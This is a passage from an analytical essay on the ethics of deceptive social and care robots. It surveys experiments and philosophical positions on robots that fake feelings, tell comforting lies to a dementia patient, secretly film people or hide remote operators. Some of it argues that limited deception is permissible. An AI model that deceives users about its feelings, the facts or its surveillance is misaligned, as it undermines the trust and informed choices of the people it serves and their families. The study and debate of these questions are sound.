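An exercise experiment in Bristol provides better evidence of a change in behaviour. In *Effective Persuasion Strategies for Socially Assistive Robots*, Winkle, Lemaignan and colleagues (2019) asked 92 adults to do a wrist-turning exercise, designed to treat tennis elbow, for as long as they liked. Participants first talked with the humanoid robot Pepper, which was controlled by a hidden operator. With one group, Pepper said it was pleased to meet them and looked forward to working together, and it responded sympathetically to their answers. With another, it asked three questions about how they preferred to exercise and claimed each time to have chosen the same answer. A neutral version talked about its own height and weight, transport in Bristol and the summer weather.

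People did 15.1 repetitions on average after the neutral conversation, 24.9 after the friendly one and 25.3 after the one about shared preferences (p < 0.001 for each compared with neutral). The experimenters stopped everyone at 30, so the true gap may have been larger. This is a substantial benefit for an exercise coach, but the volunteers had no wrist problems to treat and took part only once. Winkle and colleagues say it is unclear whether these strategies would keep working over repeated sessions.

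Ratings of the robot's trustworthiness and likeability did not differ significantly between the groups, nor did they predict how many repetitions someone did. Winkle and colleagues suggest, as one explanation, that the robot influenced people without their being aware of it. If so, asking users will not reveal how much a robot's pretended feelings affect them.

The neutral robot was a poor comparison for testing the second premise, because an honest coach would not open by talking about traffic in Bristol. The friendly version also combined a false statement, that the robot was pleased, with questions about the person's feelings that involved no deception. The questions alone may have produced much of its effect. In a fourth version, the robot said that physiotherapists had programmed it and gave facts about tennis elbow. People in that group averaged 19.5 repetitions, which was not significantly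 different from any other group.

Winkle, Caleb-Solly and colleagues (2021) later tested a better honest alternative, but only on video. In *Assessing and Addressing Ethical Risk from Anthropomorphism and Deception*, they showed 121 people online three versions of Pepper coaching an actor playing a patient with arthritis. One version expressed feelings, much as before. A franker version mentioned that people had built and programmed it, said that other patients also found the exercises difficult, and suggested that the therapist would be impressed. The third gave only instructions. Viewers rated each version from 1 to 5.

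| Robot in the video | Goodwill | Trustworthiness | Likeability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims to have feelings | 3.90 | 3.80 | 4.02 |
| Frank about being a machine | 3.72 | 3.77 | 3.87 |
| Gives instructions only | 3.06 | 3.52 | 3.31 |

The frank robot kept about four-fifths of the advantage in goodwill and likeability that the robot claiming feelings had over the one that gave only instructions. The frank robot and the one claiming feelings did not differ significantly in trustworthiness. However, 67 of 120 viewers thought the robot claiming feelings was the most motivating, while about a third chose the frank one. None of these viewers exercised, so it remains unknown how many repetitions people would do with a frank robot. The study therefore casts doubt on the second premise but does not refute it.

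Designers have other honest methods to try first. Cuijpers and IJsselsteijn (2026) reviewed 39 studies of robots that promote healthier behaviour and sorted their methods into four groups, including coaching and counselling, neither of which has to involve a false belief. In *Can Digital Personal Assistants persuade people to exercise*, a study of 48 people, suggestions from a digital assistant encouraged physical effort, virtual rewards encouraged endurance and praise reassured beginners. An assistant can honestly praise people who have earned it. The study did not compare these methods with deception, but its results make it harder to argue that a coach must pretend to have feelings.

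### Would the user agree?

Critics of benevolent deception call it paternalistic, because whoever programs the lie decides that the user is better off not knowing. The third premise is supposed to counter this objection. If users would endorse the deception once they understood it, the designer is not overriding their wishes.

Some support comes from people whom a robot had tried to influence. After the 2019 exercise session, the experimenters told participants why the robot's behaviour might count as deceptive and asked for their opinion. Winkle and colleagues report that only 3 of the 52 people who had met the friendly or like-minded robot found its behaviour unacceptable. These answers deserve more weight than approval from people who only encountered a comforting lie in a story. But many of the participants said that the robot had not fooled them, since it was obviously a machine following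 its program. Their approval therefore does not carry over to a user who believes that the robot cares. None of them belonged to a vulnerable group, either.

Some participants were more troubled by pretended attention than by pretended warmth. One complained that the robot was very friendly at first but then failed to point out an exercise done incorrectly, so it "didn't seem to have my best interests at heart". Some people may accept a robot that fakes good cheer but object to one that only appears to check their movements.

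Shim and Arkin's older participants were undecided. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), they gave an average of 3.24 to the idea that a robot may hide or misrepresent information if this helps people, and 3.0 to the idea that it should always be honest. Acceptance of deception rose slightly when the question named a particular setting.

Knowing what Maria would endorse is harder still. She can no longer understand the question, so unless she agreed to such lies in advance, others have to guess, and their guesses may reflect what is easiest for them. Sharkey and Sharkey mention that the philosopher Sissela Bok discusses well-meant deceptions such as lying to the sick and dying, which is now uncommon. The people who told those lies presumably also thought that patients were better off not knowing.

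The philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that people who imagine a relationship with a robot are deceiving themselves, which violates a duty to see the world as it is. This objection would stand even if the deception were endorsed. The duty is demanding for a healthy adult, and it is hard to see how it could bind someone with late-stage Alzheimer's, who can no longer meet it. Sharkey and Sharkey point out that it would presumably also rule out giving a robot seal to a patient with dementia, even if the seal relieved the patient's distress.

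### Harm from a deception that works

Sharkey and Sharkey, who judge deception by its effects, object for a different reason. They cite evidence that robot pets can improve the wellbeing of vulnerable people, but argue that a robot that seems to care or understand can lead people to trust it with things it cannot do. An older person might neglect human friends for the robot, confide in it without realising who else may hear, or follow unsuitable advice. Relatives might visit less because they think the robot is providing enough company. Care providers might put it in charge of decisions beyond its abilities. Sharkey and Sharkey give the example of a robot childminder that cannot tell whether a child has picked up scissors for a craft project or to poke into a toaster.

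These harms can occur even if nobody discovers the deception, so the fourth premise is too narrow because it counts only the harms of being found out. If Maria's family visit less often because the robot seems so fond of her, she loses their company even if nobody questions its affection. Comfort can also bring new worries. *Identification of Ethical Issues and Practice Recommendations*, a 2024 review of robotic coaches for older adults, describes a concern that some users may fear their robot will forget them while they are away from home.

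Much of this remains speculative. Sharkey and Sharkey acknowledge that there is little clear evidence of long-term harm to children, partly because it would be unethical to leave children with only robots for company. For adults, they cite people who became attached to bomb-disposal robots and robot vacuum cleaners. Those cases show that people form attachments to robots easily, but not that they then withdraw from one another.

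The video study by Winkle and colleagues offers some evidence of misplaced trust. Viewers also rated how much responsibility each robot should have for monitoring the patient. They gave 2.94 out of 5 to the robot that claimed feelings, 2.71 to the frank one and 2.34 to the one that only gave instructions. All three did the same job, so the robot's warmth apparently made people readier to rely on it for monitoring, which warmth does not improve. The differences were modest, and viewers gave the human therapist far more responsibility than any of the robots.

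Arkin, in *The Ethics of Robotic Deception*, suggests two situations in which deception might be worth these risks: calming someone who is panicking during a rescue, and managing patients with dementia. Arkin notes that Kant's ethics treats lying as fundamentally wrong, but that a utilitarian could approve of a lie that helps someone survive. The rescue is the stronger case because the benefit comes within minutes, there may be no time to try anything else, and the victim will probably never need that robot again. A robot that lives with a dementia patient has more time to try honest alternatives, and deception could do much more harm to the patient's trust in it.

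Arkin raises these cases to start a debate, without claiming that they justify robot deception. In *Ethics of Robotic Deception* (Technology and Society, 2018), a later version of the essay, he still asks whether a good intention warrants giving a robot the capacity to deceive. That capacity is a separate problem from any one lie, because a robot that can mislead a frightened person to help them could also do so to benefit someone else.

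Isaac and Bridewell defend giving robots the capacity to deceive. In the Gizmodo interview, Bridewell explains that such a robot would need to represent what other people believe and want. It would also need "standing norms", such as being truthful and polite, and "ulterior motives", which are goals that can override those norms. On their view, whether a deception is acceptable depends on whether the overriding goal is good. Isaac imagines a murderer asking a robot where the intended victim is. A robot that can lie could send the murderer the wrong way, while an honest one could only stay silent. The example is a good reason not to ban every lie, but it does not support lying to Maria for her own sake, because the lie benefits the intended victim and not the person deceived.

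Bridewell also argues that a deceptive robot does not force anyone to believe it, since people weigh what they hear by its source, context and content. That is reasonable for an alert adult talking to a robot with a known record, but it fails for Maria, who can no longer check the robot's answers against what she knows. Even alert adults had no warning in the card game with the two robot lamps, where the Advisor gave nine good tips before the bad one.

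Matthias (2015), in *Robot lies in health care*, takes the objection more seriously by starting from trust and autonomy, the values critics think deception threatens. Matthias sets four criteria that a robot's deception must meet to be permissible, and holds that deception may even be morally called for in some cases. On this view, each use needs its own justification. Carli and Najjar (2023), in *Reconsidering Deception in Social Robotics*, also reject a complete ban and suggest adjusting the degree of deception to the user's vulnerability. But vulnerability can be a reason for more deception or for less, because someone with severe dementia may gain the most from a comforting lie and is also the least able to notice when a lie harms them.

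### One lie a day

A single laboratory session cannot show how the risk of discovery builds up in a home. The following illustration uses assumed figures, not measurements. Suppose a robot tells one comforting lie a day, each lie has a 5% chance of discovery, and the chances are independent. The probability that all thirty lies in a month go unnoticed is 0.95 multiplied by itself thirty times, or about 0.21. The probability of at least one discovery is

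1 − 0.95^30 ≈ 0.79, or 79%.

The probability that the user has discovered at least one lie passes one half on the fourteenth day. To keep it to 5% over the whole month, the designer would have to make each lie convincing enough that the user had only about a 0.17% chance of discovering it, or about 1 in 600.

Repeated lies can still be worth telling when discovery is likely, because their benefits add up along with the risk. Let each undiscovered lie bring 1 unit of comfort, and let discovery do *C* units of harm and end the lying. If each lie has a 5% chance of discovery, a single lie brings 0.95 units of comfort on average and does 0.05*C* units of harm, so it is worth telling if *C* is below 19. Over thirty days, the robot tells 14.9 undiscovered lies on average, with an expected harm of 0.79*C*, so the break-even point is still 19.

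Daily use shifts the balance against deception because a discovered lie does more harm. If a visitor notices that a museum robot is flattering them, the loss is small, say 5 units. A robot at home also gives honest medication reminders and reports to the family, and a discovered lie casts doubt on all of them. Suppose this lost reliance adds another 35 units to the loss.

| | Museum robot, one lie | Home robot, up to thirty lies |
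|---|---|---|
| Chance of discovery | 5% | 79% |
| Expected benefit | 0.95 | 14.9 |
| Cost if discovered | 5 | 40 |
| Expected cost | 0.25 | 31.4 |
| Balance | +0.70 | −16.5 |

In practice, the chances of a user discovering each lie would not be independent. If one user in twenty sees through such lies at once and the rest never do, the chance of discovery is still only 5% after a month. If people grow more suspicious over time, as the whack-a-mole players did, the chance could exceed 79%. The benefit of a lie may also shrink with repetition. By the thirtieth evening, "I'm so pleased to see you" may no longer encourage anyone to exercise, but it could still expose the deception.

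In Maria's home, the robot's lies would benefit Maria but harm her daughter. Maria would forget each lie and go on being comforted. Her daughter, who relies on the robot's reports about the pills, would be the one to discover the lies.

Telling fewer lies would reduce the expected loss but not turn it into a gain. If discovery does 40 units of harm, a lie is worth telling only if it brings more than about 2.1 units of comfort, however rarely the robot lies. The answer about Steven might bring that much. A routine claim to enjoy her company probably wouldn't, especially if an honest robot could cheer her up nearly as well.

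## Limits on what a robot may deceive about, whom and where

Maria's doctor and family might accept the robot's answer about Steven and still not want it to lie about anything else. Under bounded use, they would settle in advance which deceptions the robot may use, by setting four limits:

- the kind of deception, meaning whether it concerns the outside world, a feeling the robot lacks or a capacity it hides;
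- the stakes, meaning what could happen if the person acts on the false belief;
- the person, including how much they can understand and whether they have agreed;
- the setting, meaning where the robot may deceive and during what activity.

A deception has to fall within all four limits. Most of the evidence on where people would set these limits comes from surveys about imagined robots, which measure approval and provide little evidence about trust.

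### Lies, feigned soreness and secret filming

Rosero and colleagues gave each of 498 people one of their three stories and asked them to rate their approval of the robot's behaviour from −100 to +100. Mean approval was 22.7 for the comforting lie to Maria, −39.3 for the shop robot that complained of soreness, and −74.6 for the housekeeper robot that secretly filmed a guest. Participants also rated the filming as the most deceptive, at 78.3 out of 100. They found the lie and the feigned soreness about equally deceptive (62.4 and 60.4), so perceived deceptiveness can't explain why they approved of the lie but not the feigned soreness.

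Of the 169 people who read about Maria, 98 justified the lie as sparing her feelings or preventing harm, and only 10 said that nothing could justify it. Of the 161 who read about the filming, 38 suggested a purpose such as deterring burglars or checking the cleaning, while 58 called it unjustifiable. Opinions of the lie still varied widely, with a standard deviation of 59 in approval scores, so a sizeable minority probably disapproved.

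Participants also said whether anyone besides the robot had behaved deceptively. In the filming story, 111 named the owner or manager of the house and 16 named the robot's programmer or maker. In each of the other two stories, at least three-quarters of participants named nobody besides the robot. A company that scripts comforting lies may therefore attract less blame than a landlord who hides a camera, even though people decided the robot's behavior in both cases.

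Rosero and colleagues tested each kind of deception with a single story, and the stories also differed in who benefited. The lie comforted Maria, the filming served the owner, and the robot's complaint of soreness left another worker to carry a couch. Participants may therefore have been judging who gained and who lost out, rather than the kind of deception. To separate these effects, researchers would need stories such as one where a robot lies to a guest about a broken heater to save the owner money, or one where a robot has an undisclosed sensor that detects falls. The experiment also did not measure trust, so it cannot show how much trust Maria's daughter would lose if she discovered any of these deceptions.

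### Is a hidden camera a betrayal?

Danaher also treats hidden state deception as the worst kind, but for a different reason. The argument starts from the philosopher Avishai Margalit's distinction between thin and thick relations. Thin relations, such as a sale under contract, carry few duties, while thick relations, such as family and friendship, rest on shared history and a sense of belonging and carry duties of loyalty. Betrayal gives someone good reason to reconsider what a thick relation meant. It usually involves a third party, as when a husband has an affair.

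Danaher argues that people can have thick relations with some robots. Companies sell robots as companions and carers, and a robot that shares someone's daily life can build up a sense of common history with them. If it secretly records that person for somebody else, it breaks a duty of loyalty. The manufacturer cannot reply that the robot owed its loyalty to the company, because the company was never part of that shared life. On this view, secret recording by a companion robot is worse than the same recording by an ordinary gadget, and harder to justify by appealing to some wider benefit.

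Danaher acknowledges the irony that the camera is a betrayal of Maria only if her relationship with the robot was real, and that it was real only if the robot's displays of affection count as genuine. Anyone who thinks, like Turkle, that simulated feeling is never feeling needs another explanation of why the camera is wrong.

Privacy is a reason to limit hidden recording by robots, whether or not the recording counts as betrayal. Rosero and colleagues recount how test versions of a Roomba robot vacuum cleaner photographed people in their homes, including children and people on the toilet. Contractors labelled the images as training data, and some ended up in social media groups. The manufacturer, iRobot, said that the people had agreed to the collection. The exposure was serious even though few owners have a close relationship with a vacuum cleaner. As a fallback, Danaher points to the special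 duties that lawyers owe their clients and trustees owe their beneficiaries. Extending such duties to care robots would protect the people they look after without anyone having to decide whether a robot can be a friend.

Sætra accepts that hidden state deception can be betrayal but thinks that feigning a state can be too. People cannot see a robot's internal states, so they infer them from its outward behaviour. If a robot looks sad while delivering bad news, they may conclude that it has some empathy. Sætra holds that deception amounts to betrayal wherever people expect the truth, and Maria expects a robot's smile to be as truthful as its words.

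This reply exposes a practical weakness in any rule that bans hidden cameras but permits feigned smiles. The smile makes people less suspicious of the camera, and Danaher concedes that a robot can use one signal to distract from something else. But Sætra's argument does not show that all feigned feelings do comparable harm. Few people in the Bristol exercise experiment objected to the robot's pretended friendliness, whereas most of Rosero's readers disapproved of the robot that pretended to be sore. The Bristol robot got people to exercise more, as the session intended, while the shop robot got a colleague to do its work. A sensible limit would ban hidden recording outright and judge feigned feelings by what they lead people to do.

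### Four levels of humanlike pretence

Feigned states range from a friendly face to a declaration of love, and designers need a way to distinguish them. Babel and colleagues propose four levels based on three claims a robot can make, each building on the one before. A robot claims humanlikeness by looking, moving or speaking like a person, agency by presenting itself as having its own goals, and selfhood by professing feelings or a lasting identity.

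| Level | What the machine claims | Typical line | Suggested uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: no deception | Nothing humanlike | A beep | Cleaning and delivery robots, drones |
| 1: transparent | Humanlikeness, while denying agency | "I'm just a machine" | Most applications, including information assistants |
| 2: implicit | Humanlikeness and agency | "I'll think about it" | Exercise coaches, children's learning tools |
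| 3: explicit | Humanlikeness, agency and selfhood | "I love our chats" | Rare life-or-death cases, such as preventing a suicide |

The level depends on what the machine claims, so a single sentence can change it. A robot vacuum cleaner is normally at level 0. If it says "I love to vacuum!", it moves to level 3, and if it adds that it is a robot and cannot love anything, it drops to level 1. A designer could check each line of a robot's script this way.

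Some of a robot's statements are hard to place on the scale. Babel and colleagues put a coach that says "I believe in you! Keep going!" at level 2, but their definition of level 3 includes claiming to have beliefs. The statement belongs at level 2 only if users hear it as a figure of speech. Babel and colleagues call the scale a preliminary draft and report no experiment testing whether users or designers would sort machines the same way.

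They would also require consent at every level, from the user or a guardian. A clause in a user agreement would not be enough, so the machine would explain to the user its objectives, the methods it may use and the risks, with examples. That might work for a cancer patient who agrees before chemotherapy that a robot may claim to be upset about missed medication, though remembering the agreement could weaken the effect. It is much less realistic when a robot tells a stranger on a ledge "I will miss you if you die". Level 3 seems easiest to defend in that case, but the robot may have had no chance to ask for consent.

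The scale covers only what a machine claims about itself. A level 0 cleaning robot could still film a guest in secret, and a robot with no face or feelings could falsely tell Maria that Steven will be home soon. Designers who use the scale need separate limits on lies and hidden recording.

### Stakes and age

How much people would let a robot deceive depends partly on what could go wrong. Melo Cruz, Chen and colleagues ran three online surveys of American adults in early 2023, reported in *To Deceive or Not to Deceive* (not the economics experiment of the same title described earlier). They asked about an instructor who falsely encourages a 70-year-old learning to sort pills, a swimming teacher who promises to catch a child at the deep end without intending to, and a player who lets a child or an older adult win the board game Connect 4 by playing badly or allowing them to cheat.

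The deceiver was a human in the first survey (86 people) and a robot in the second (82 people). The third survey (78 people) added videos of the robot for every scenario except swimming. The table shows the percentage of answers that accepted deception.

| Scenario | Human, text | Robot, text | Robot, video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting pills, older adult | 24% | 14% | 23% |
| Learning to swim, child | 29% | 18% | 33% (text only) |
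| Board game, older adult | 62% | 60% | 52% |
| Board game, child | 71% | 51% | 51% |

Large majorities opposed deception about pills and swimming, while opinion on the games was more evenly split when a robot did the deceiving. In the second survey, 61% of people who rejected all deception about pills said mistakes could cause serious harm or death. A third of those who rejected the swimming lie expected the child to stop trusting robots or teachers.

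Each person answered several versions of a scenario, in which the learner was calm or frustrated and doing well or badly. Melo Cruz and colleagues pooled these answers, so the 86 people in the first survey supplied 613 answers about pills. Their tests treat the answers as independent, which overstates the certainty of the smaller differences. The majorities against deception over pills and swimming are too large for this to matter. Melo Cruz and colleagues also warn that the scenarios are not directly comparable. Even the word "game" might have made deception sound more acceptable.

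Under Danaher's rule, a robot may tell an ordinary lie whenever a human in its place could. Melo Cruz and colleagues likewise conclude that people judge deception by robots and by humans in much the same way. Their own figures cast some doubt on this, since letting a child win was accepted in 71% of answers when the opponent was human but in only 51% when it was a robot.

Age seemed to matter only when the learner was calm and doing well. In that situation, 24 people in the second survey would let the robot deceive the child at the pool but not the older adult with the pills, and 5 chose the reverse. The third survey gave a similar result (18 against 3). There was no significant difference when both learners were frustrated.

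But the two learners were doing different things. The swimming teacher lies once and the child finds out on hitting the water, whereas the instructor with the pills might lie repeatedly without the learner noticing. The board game is a better test of age because both players do the same thing, and age made a significant difference in only one of its six robot comparisons. Some respondents called it insulting to let an older adult win, and a healthy 70-year-old would have reason to agree. Age alone is therefore a poor basis for a limit, and it makes more sense to ask whether the person can understand what the robot is doing, notice a deception and say no to it.

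Deception in a high-risk situation can be helpful or dangerous. If a robot tells someone they sorted their pills correctly when they didn't, they could take a dangerous dose. But a false claim of affection might persuade someone on a ledge not to jump. A rule that bans deception in all high-risk situations would forbid both lies. The limit should depend on what the person is likely to do after the lie, compared with after an honest answer.

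### A robot that teases

Turkish ice cream vendors tease customers by repeatedly whisking the cone out of reach before handing it over. In *The Turkish Ice Cream Robot*, Kim, El-Helou and colleagues reproduced the routine with a robot arm that held an imitation cone on a 55-centimetre rod. They recruited 91 people and analysed data from 90. Each person reached for the cone in two handovers, in random order, one plain and one with five tricks, such as hopping the cone sideways or twisting it away from the approaching hand. Nobody knew beforehand that the robot would tease them, and some never managed to take the cone when it did.

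People found the teasing more enjoyable and engaging than the plain handover, but they rated the teasing robot as less reliable, ethical, transparent and benevolent, and felt less safe with it. The drops in reliability and perceived safety had slightly larger effect sizes (0.50 each) than the gain in pleasure (0.45), on a measure where 0.14 counts as large. Ratings of the robot's competence rose slightly, presumably because the tricks looked skilful. An overall score for performance trust, which averages competence with reliability, would have partly concealed the drop in reliability.

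Kim and colleagues found no clear evidence that designers can limit the damage to trust by keeping a robot's teasing short. They tested three lengths, with the shortest half as long as the middle version and the longest twice as long as the middle version. Ratings of the teasing robot did not differ significantly between the lengths. Even the shortest version lowered ratings of reliability, transparency, benevolence and perceived safety, though its effect on the ethics rating was not significant. Each length had only about 30 participants, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit of shorter teasing.

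Kim and colleagues suggest that playful deception suits entertainment, hospitality and shops, and that the loss of trust would probably be unacceptable in healthcare. That is plausible, but they tested the deception only in a laboratory. Unlike the volunteers, people who stop at a Turkish ice cream stand often know the act and have chosen to watch it. Researchers could test whether the setting protects trust by running the same tricks at a fairground stall and in a hospital canteen. They could then ask people to rely on the robot for something else, because a low reliability score straight after the teasing may only mean that people noticed the robot withholding the cone.

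This limit is harder to apply to a home robot because it does many jobs in one place. Maria's robot might bluff at cards after lunch and bring her pills at six. If "the home" counts as a single setting, either the robot has to stop bluffing or it is also allowed to deceive her about her pills. It would be better to permit deception by activity, and to have the robot announce clearly when a game starts and ends. Kim and colleagues did not test whether trust recovers after the game ends.

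### Answering Maria

Human carers already face Maria's question. *Care That Matters*, a study of nursing-home care, describes a confused resident who had dressed up to leave and asked where her husband was. A member of staff told her he was with their son at the cottage, although her husband had died several years before. According to research cited in *Fake bus stops for persons with dementia?*, more than 90% of carers occasionally lie to the people with dementia they look after. *An ethnographic study to develop a taxonomy of lies* reports that many professionals admit to lying even when it breaks their codes of practice. Such lies are common, but that does not settle whether a robot should tell them.

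**Kind.** The answer about Steven is an ordinary lie about the outside world, so on Danaher's view the robot may tell it if a good human carer could. *Social Robots for People Living with Dementia* describes a hierarchy by Dresser that starts with distraction and redirection and allows outright lies only as a last resort, to protect someone from physical or psychological harm. Casey, Lynch and colleagues (2020), in *To Lie or Not to Lie*, held focus groups with 14 people with memory problems and 18 carers. All of them rejected lying meant to deceive but accepted a "good" or "white" lie in certain circumstances. The views of those with memory problems carry extra weight because carers usually make these decisions for them. However, Maria's dementia is probably more advanced than that of people who can take part in a focus group.

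The danger of telling Maria that Steven "will be home soon" depends on what she does next. The lie may settle her if she is sitting in her armchair, but it also gives her a reason to wait up for him or go out to meet him. The lie about the cottage was safer in this respect because it gave the resident no reason to expect her husband that evening. A robot that tells Maria any such lie would need to keep checking whether she is heading for the door.

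**Person.** Carers often remind people with early dementia of the date, where they are and who their relatives are. Cox, Cheong and Ooi (2023), in *The use of deception in dementia-care robots*, explain that the same reminders can distress people in the later stages, when carers may turn to comforting lies. A robot following this practice would have to judge how much each person understands, which Cox and colleagues say is technically difficult. It would be safer for Maria's doctor and family to approve this answer for her alone, so that the robot tells the truth if her daughter asks the same question. Ideally, Maria would have said what she wanted while she could still discuss it.

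Even then, the lie would fail a strict reading of Matthias's four criteria for robots in healthcare. As Cox and colleagues summarise them, a lie must serve the patient's best interests, increase their autonomy, avoid harm and be transparent. The lie about Steven may comfort Maria, but it does not obviously give her more control over her life, and it is transparent only to the people around her.

The permission would cover only this one question, when Maria asks it at home, and should not extend to her treatment. The nursing-home staff in *Care That Matters* also mixed medicine into a resident's yogurt without telling her. A robot allowed to deceive Maria whenever doing so would keep her calm could easily end up deceiving her about her pills.

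The robot should try redirecting Maria before lying to her. It could say, "You're thinking about Steven. Shall we look at your wedding photographs?" This neither corrects her false belief nor adds to it. "Let's tidy up before he gets here" would also redirect her, but it is as deceptive as the original answer because it implies that he is coming.

Rosero's participants had no such option to consider. In their story, the alternatives to lying were telling Maria a painful truth or ignoring her, and they might have approved of the lie less if the robot had first offered to talk about Steven.

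Redirection can be harmful. Cox and colleagues describe a study of Norwegian nursing homes by Øye and Jacobsen that classes diverting a resident's attention as informal restraint. In one example, staff showed a resident photographs during a wash the resident might otherwise have resisted. The objection is weaker in Maria's case because redirecting her question does not force anything on her. It would be stronger if the robot brought out the photographs whenever she tried to leave the house.

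Suppose redirection fails and Maria asks directly, "Is he dead?" Changing the subject again would be an obvious evasion, the truth could devastate her, and "no" is a blunter lie than anything her family approved. The four limits require the robot to consider distress but don't specify how much distress would justify that lie. They also don't help when an approved lie stops working. Cox and colleagues note that comforting lies can lose their effect with use, so carers have to find new ones. A robot with a fixed list of lies would eventually run out, and one that made up its own would say things nobody had approved.

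Whether a lie is a last resort also depends on how much help is available. Cox and colleagues point out that some deception in care homes may result from a shortage of staff. Someone who could sit with Maria in the evenings might comfort her without lying, so a last-resort rule would allow more lies in a home that can't afford to hire that person.

The limits also depend on agreement among the people setting them. Maria's daughter may want the robot to be honest while a brother wants their mother kept calm. Both could accept all four limits and still disagree about this lie. The staff in *Care That Matters* felt forced to keep lying when relatives had hidden the truth from a resident. A robot would be in much the same position if whoever set it up had already told Maria that Steven was away.

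## Telling users the truth about the robot

Maria's daughter and son may never agree on what the robot should tell their mother about Steven, but both would want to know what it does tell her. Disclosure can cover several facts about a robot, and a family can know one without knowing the others. Some of these facts are of little use if people learn them too late.

| What to disclose | In Maria's home | When it helps |
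|---|---|---|
| Machine nature | The robot is not alive | Before first use |
| Missing capacities | It feels nothing and cannot tell when she is unwell | Before anyone relies on it |
| A remote operator | A company employee can see through its cameras and move its arms | Before and during each session |
| Data collection | It films the room and stores the video | Before filming starts |
| A particular lie | It said that Steven was coming home | Usually afterwards, because a warning defeats the lie |

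If the family learn about the camera after a month, they can switch it off, but they cannot take back what they said in front of it. There is more time to correct a lie, since an explanation the same evening may still come before anyone acts on the false belief.

### Three experiments with children

Children who know that a robot is a machine often still treat it as a companion. In earlier studies, they attributed feelings and free will to a robot even after watching someone program it. In *Effects of Framing a Robot as a Social Agent*, experimenters introduced a robot to young children as either a machine or a social agent before a ten-minute game. The introduction only subtly affected where the children looked, although more parents in the social-agent group said their child had been talkative and less shy.

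Van Straten, Peter and colleagues (2020) at the University of Amsterdam suspected that such studies had disclosed the wrong fact, because a child can believe both that people built a robot and that it has a mind. In *Transparency about a Robot's Lack of Human Psychological Capacities*, they therefore told children which mental abilities the robot lacked.

In one study, 144 children aged 8 and 9 at Dutch primary schools each spent about 12 minutes with Nao, a small humanoid robot that chatted, mimed sports for the child to guess, told a story and danced. An experimenter interrupted 14 times to talk to the child. She told half the children that Nao had no favourite colour, felt nothing and did not care if it lost a game. She also demonstrated some of its limits. She turned Nao to face the wrong way, and it carried on. She had the child answer "pizza" when Nao had replies ready only for fries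 and pancakes, and it could not respond properly. The other half heard remarks of the same length about fairy tales, football and other topics, and Nao said the same things to both groups.

| Average rating, 1 to 5 | Heard unrelated remarks | Heard what Nao lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Nao is alive | 2.95 | 1.79 |
| Nao thinks, feels and chooses | 3.53 | 1.60 |
| Nao is like me | 2.74 | 1.89 |
| It felt like being with a person | 3.78 | 3.46 |
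| Closeness to Nao | 3.89 | 3.75 |
| Trust in Nao | 4.33 | 3.89 |

Every difference except the one in closeness was statistically significant, but closeness may still have fallen. The averages and standard deviations that van Straten and colleagues report are compatible with anything from a slight rise to a fall of nearly 0.4 points, almost as large as the fall in trust. Trust also varied much more among the children who heard about Nao's limits (a standard deviation of 0.94, against 0.53 in the comparison group). Some of them may have lost a lot of trust and others hardly any, though the comparison group's ratings were so close to the top of the scale that they had little room to vary.

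The experimenters did not tell any of the 144 children until the end that an assistant in the room was controlling Nao. Most of the children had not noticed. *The wizard and I* (2022) tested the effects of disclosing such control with 168 children aged 7 to 10, who each met Nao once. The experimenters disclosed the remote control to some children and hid it from others. Within each group, Nao described itself to some children but not to the rest. Disclosing the control made Nao seem less autonomous and less humanlike, and self-description made it seem less similar to the child. Neither significantly affected trust, closeness or how alive Nao seemed.

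In the 2020 experiment, an adult explained Nao's limits, partly because children find adults more credible and partly because a robot that explains its lack of self-awareness appears to have some. *Transparent robots* (2023) reports an experiment with 276 children aged 8 to 10 in which the robot did the explaining. Children who heard the robot acknowledge that it was a machine without human mental abilities felt less close to it and trusted it less than children who did not. A statistical analysis linked both effects to seeing the robot as less humanlike, while feeling less similar to the robot helped explain only the lower closeness.

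It may matter who does the explaining. A child who hears from an adult that Nao has no feelings can go on liking Nao, but might take it as a rejection if Nao said it. The difference in sample size is at least as likely an explanation, because an experiment with 276 children can detect a small drop in closeness that one with 144 would miss.

### Is lower trust a loss?

Whether these children lost anything depends on what they had been trusting the robot to do. The 2020 questionnaire included questions about whether Nao was honest and trustworthy and could keep one of the child's secrets. In *Child-robot relationship formation*, Van Straten, Peter and Kühne (2019) define trust partly as expecting someone to keep their promises. A machine that says only what someone has put into its computer cannot make a promise in the ordinary sense, so a child who stops expecting it to keep promises has learned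 something true about the robot.

But van Straten and colleagues also suggest that children may have lost trust in Nao by mistake. Nao never mentioned the limits that the experimenter kept pointing out, so children may have concluded that it was hiding them. If so, Nao seemed dishonest only because the experiment had the experimenter describe those limits instead of the robot.

The results on remote control are also evidence against the idea that children were calibrating their trust. Whether a secret is safe with Nao depends far more on whether an adult is controlling it than on whether it has feelings. Yet trust fell when children heard that Nao has no feelings and did not change detectably when they knew an adult was controlling it. The comparison is rough, because the two experiments differed in the children's ages and in how the children learned the truth.

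A single trust score cannot show whether people's trust is well calibrated, because calibration depends on when they rely on a robot and the score measures only how much they trust it overall. Experimenters could give children some questions that Nao answers correctly and others that it gets wrong, and count how often the children follow its answer on each type of question. The figures below are hypothetical examples of possible results.

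| | Follow Nao when it is right | Follow Nao when it is wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disclosure | 90% | 90% | 0 points |
| Disclosure lowers trust across the board | 60% | 60% | 0 points |
| Disclosure improves calibration | 85% | 30% | 55 points |

If the questions were split evenly between the two kinds, children would follow Nao about 60% of the time after either disclosure, so a questionnaire about trust in general could easily miss the difference between the disclosures' effects. A similar test would work for moral trust. Children could meet two robots, one that stores what it hears and one that does not, learn which is which, and then choose which one to tell a secret.

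### When a person is operating the robot

In October 2025, 1X Technologies opened preorders for NEO, a $20,000 humanoid robot that does household chores with help from remote operators. *Privacy Risks Highlighted as 1X Technologies Launches NEO Humanoid Robot for Homes* (2025), an entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, warns that the robot's cameras, microphones and remote operation could expose private life to outsiders, though it records no actual harm.

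1X has been open about using operators. Ynetnews's *NEO* reports that its chief executive, Bernt Børnich, told *The Wall Street Journal* that people would carry out the more complex tasks remotely at launch. Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot 'NEO' Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores* reports that owners schedule these sessions, choose the tasks and can bar the robot from parts of the home. But according to OODA Loop's *1x neo household robot set to launch by the end of 2026*, the company had not specified which tasks the robot would do alone. Buyers therefore know that a stranger may look through NEO's cameras, but not how often this will be necessary.

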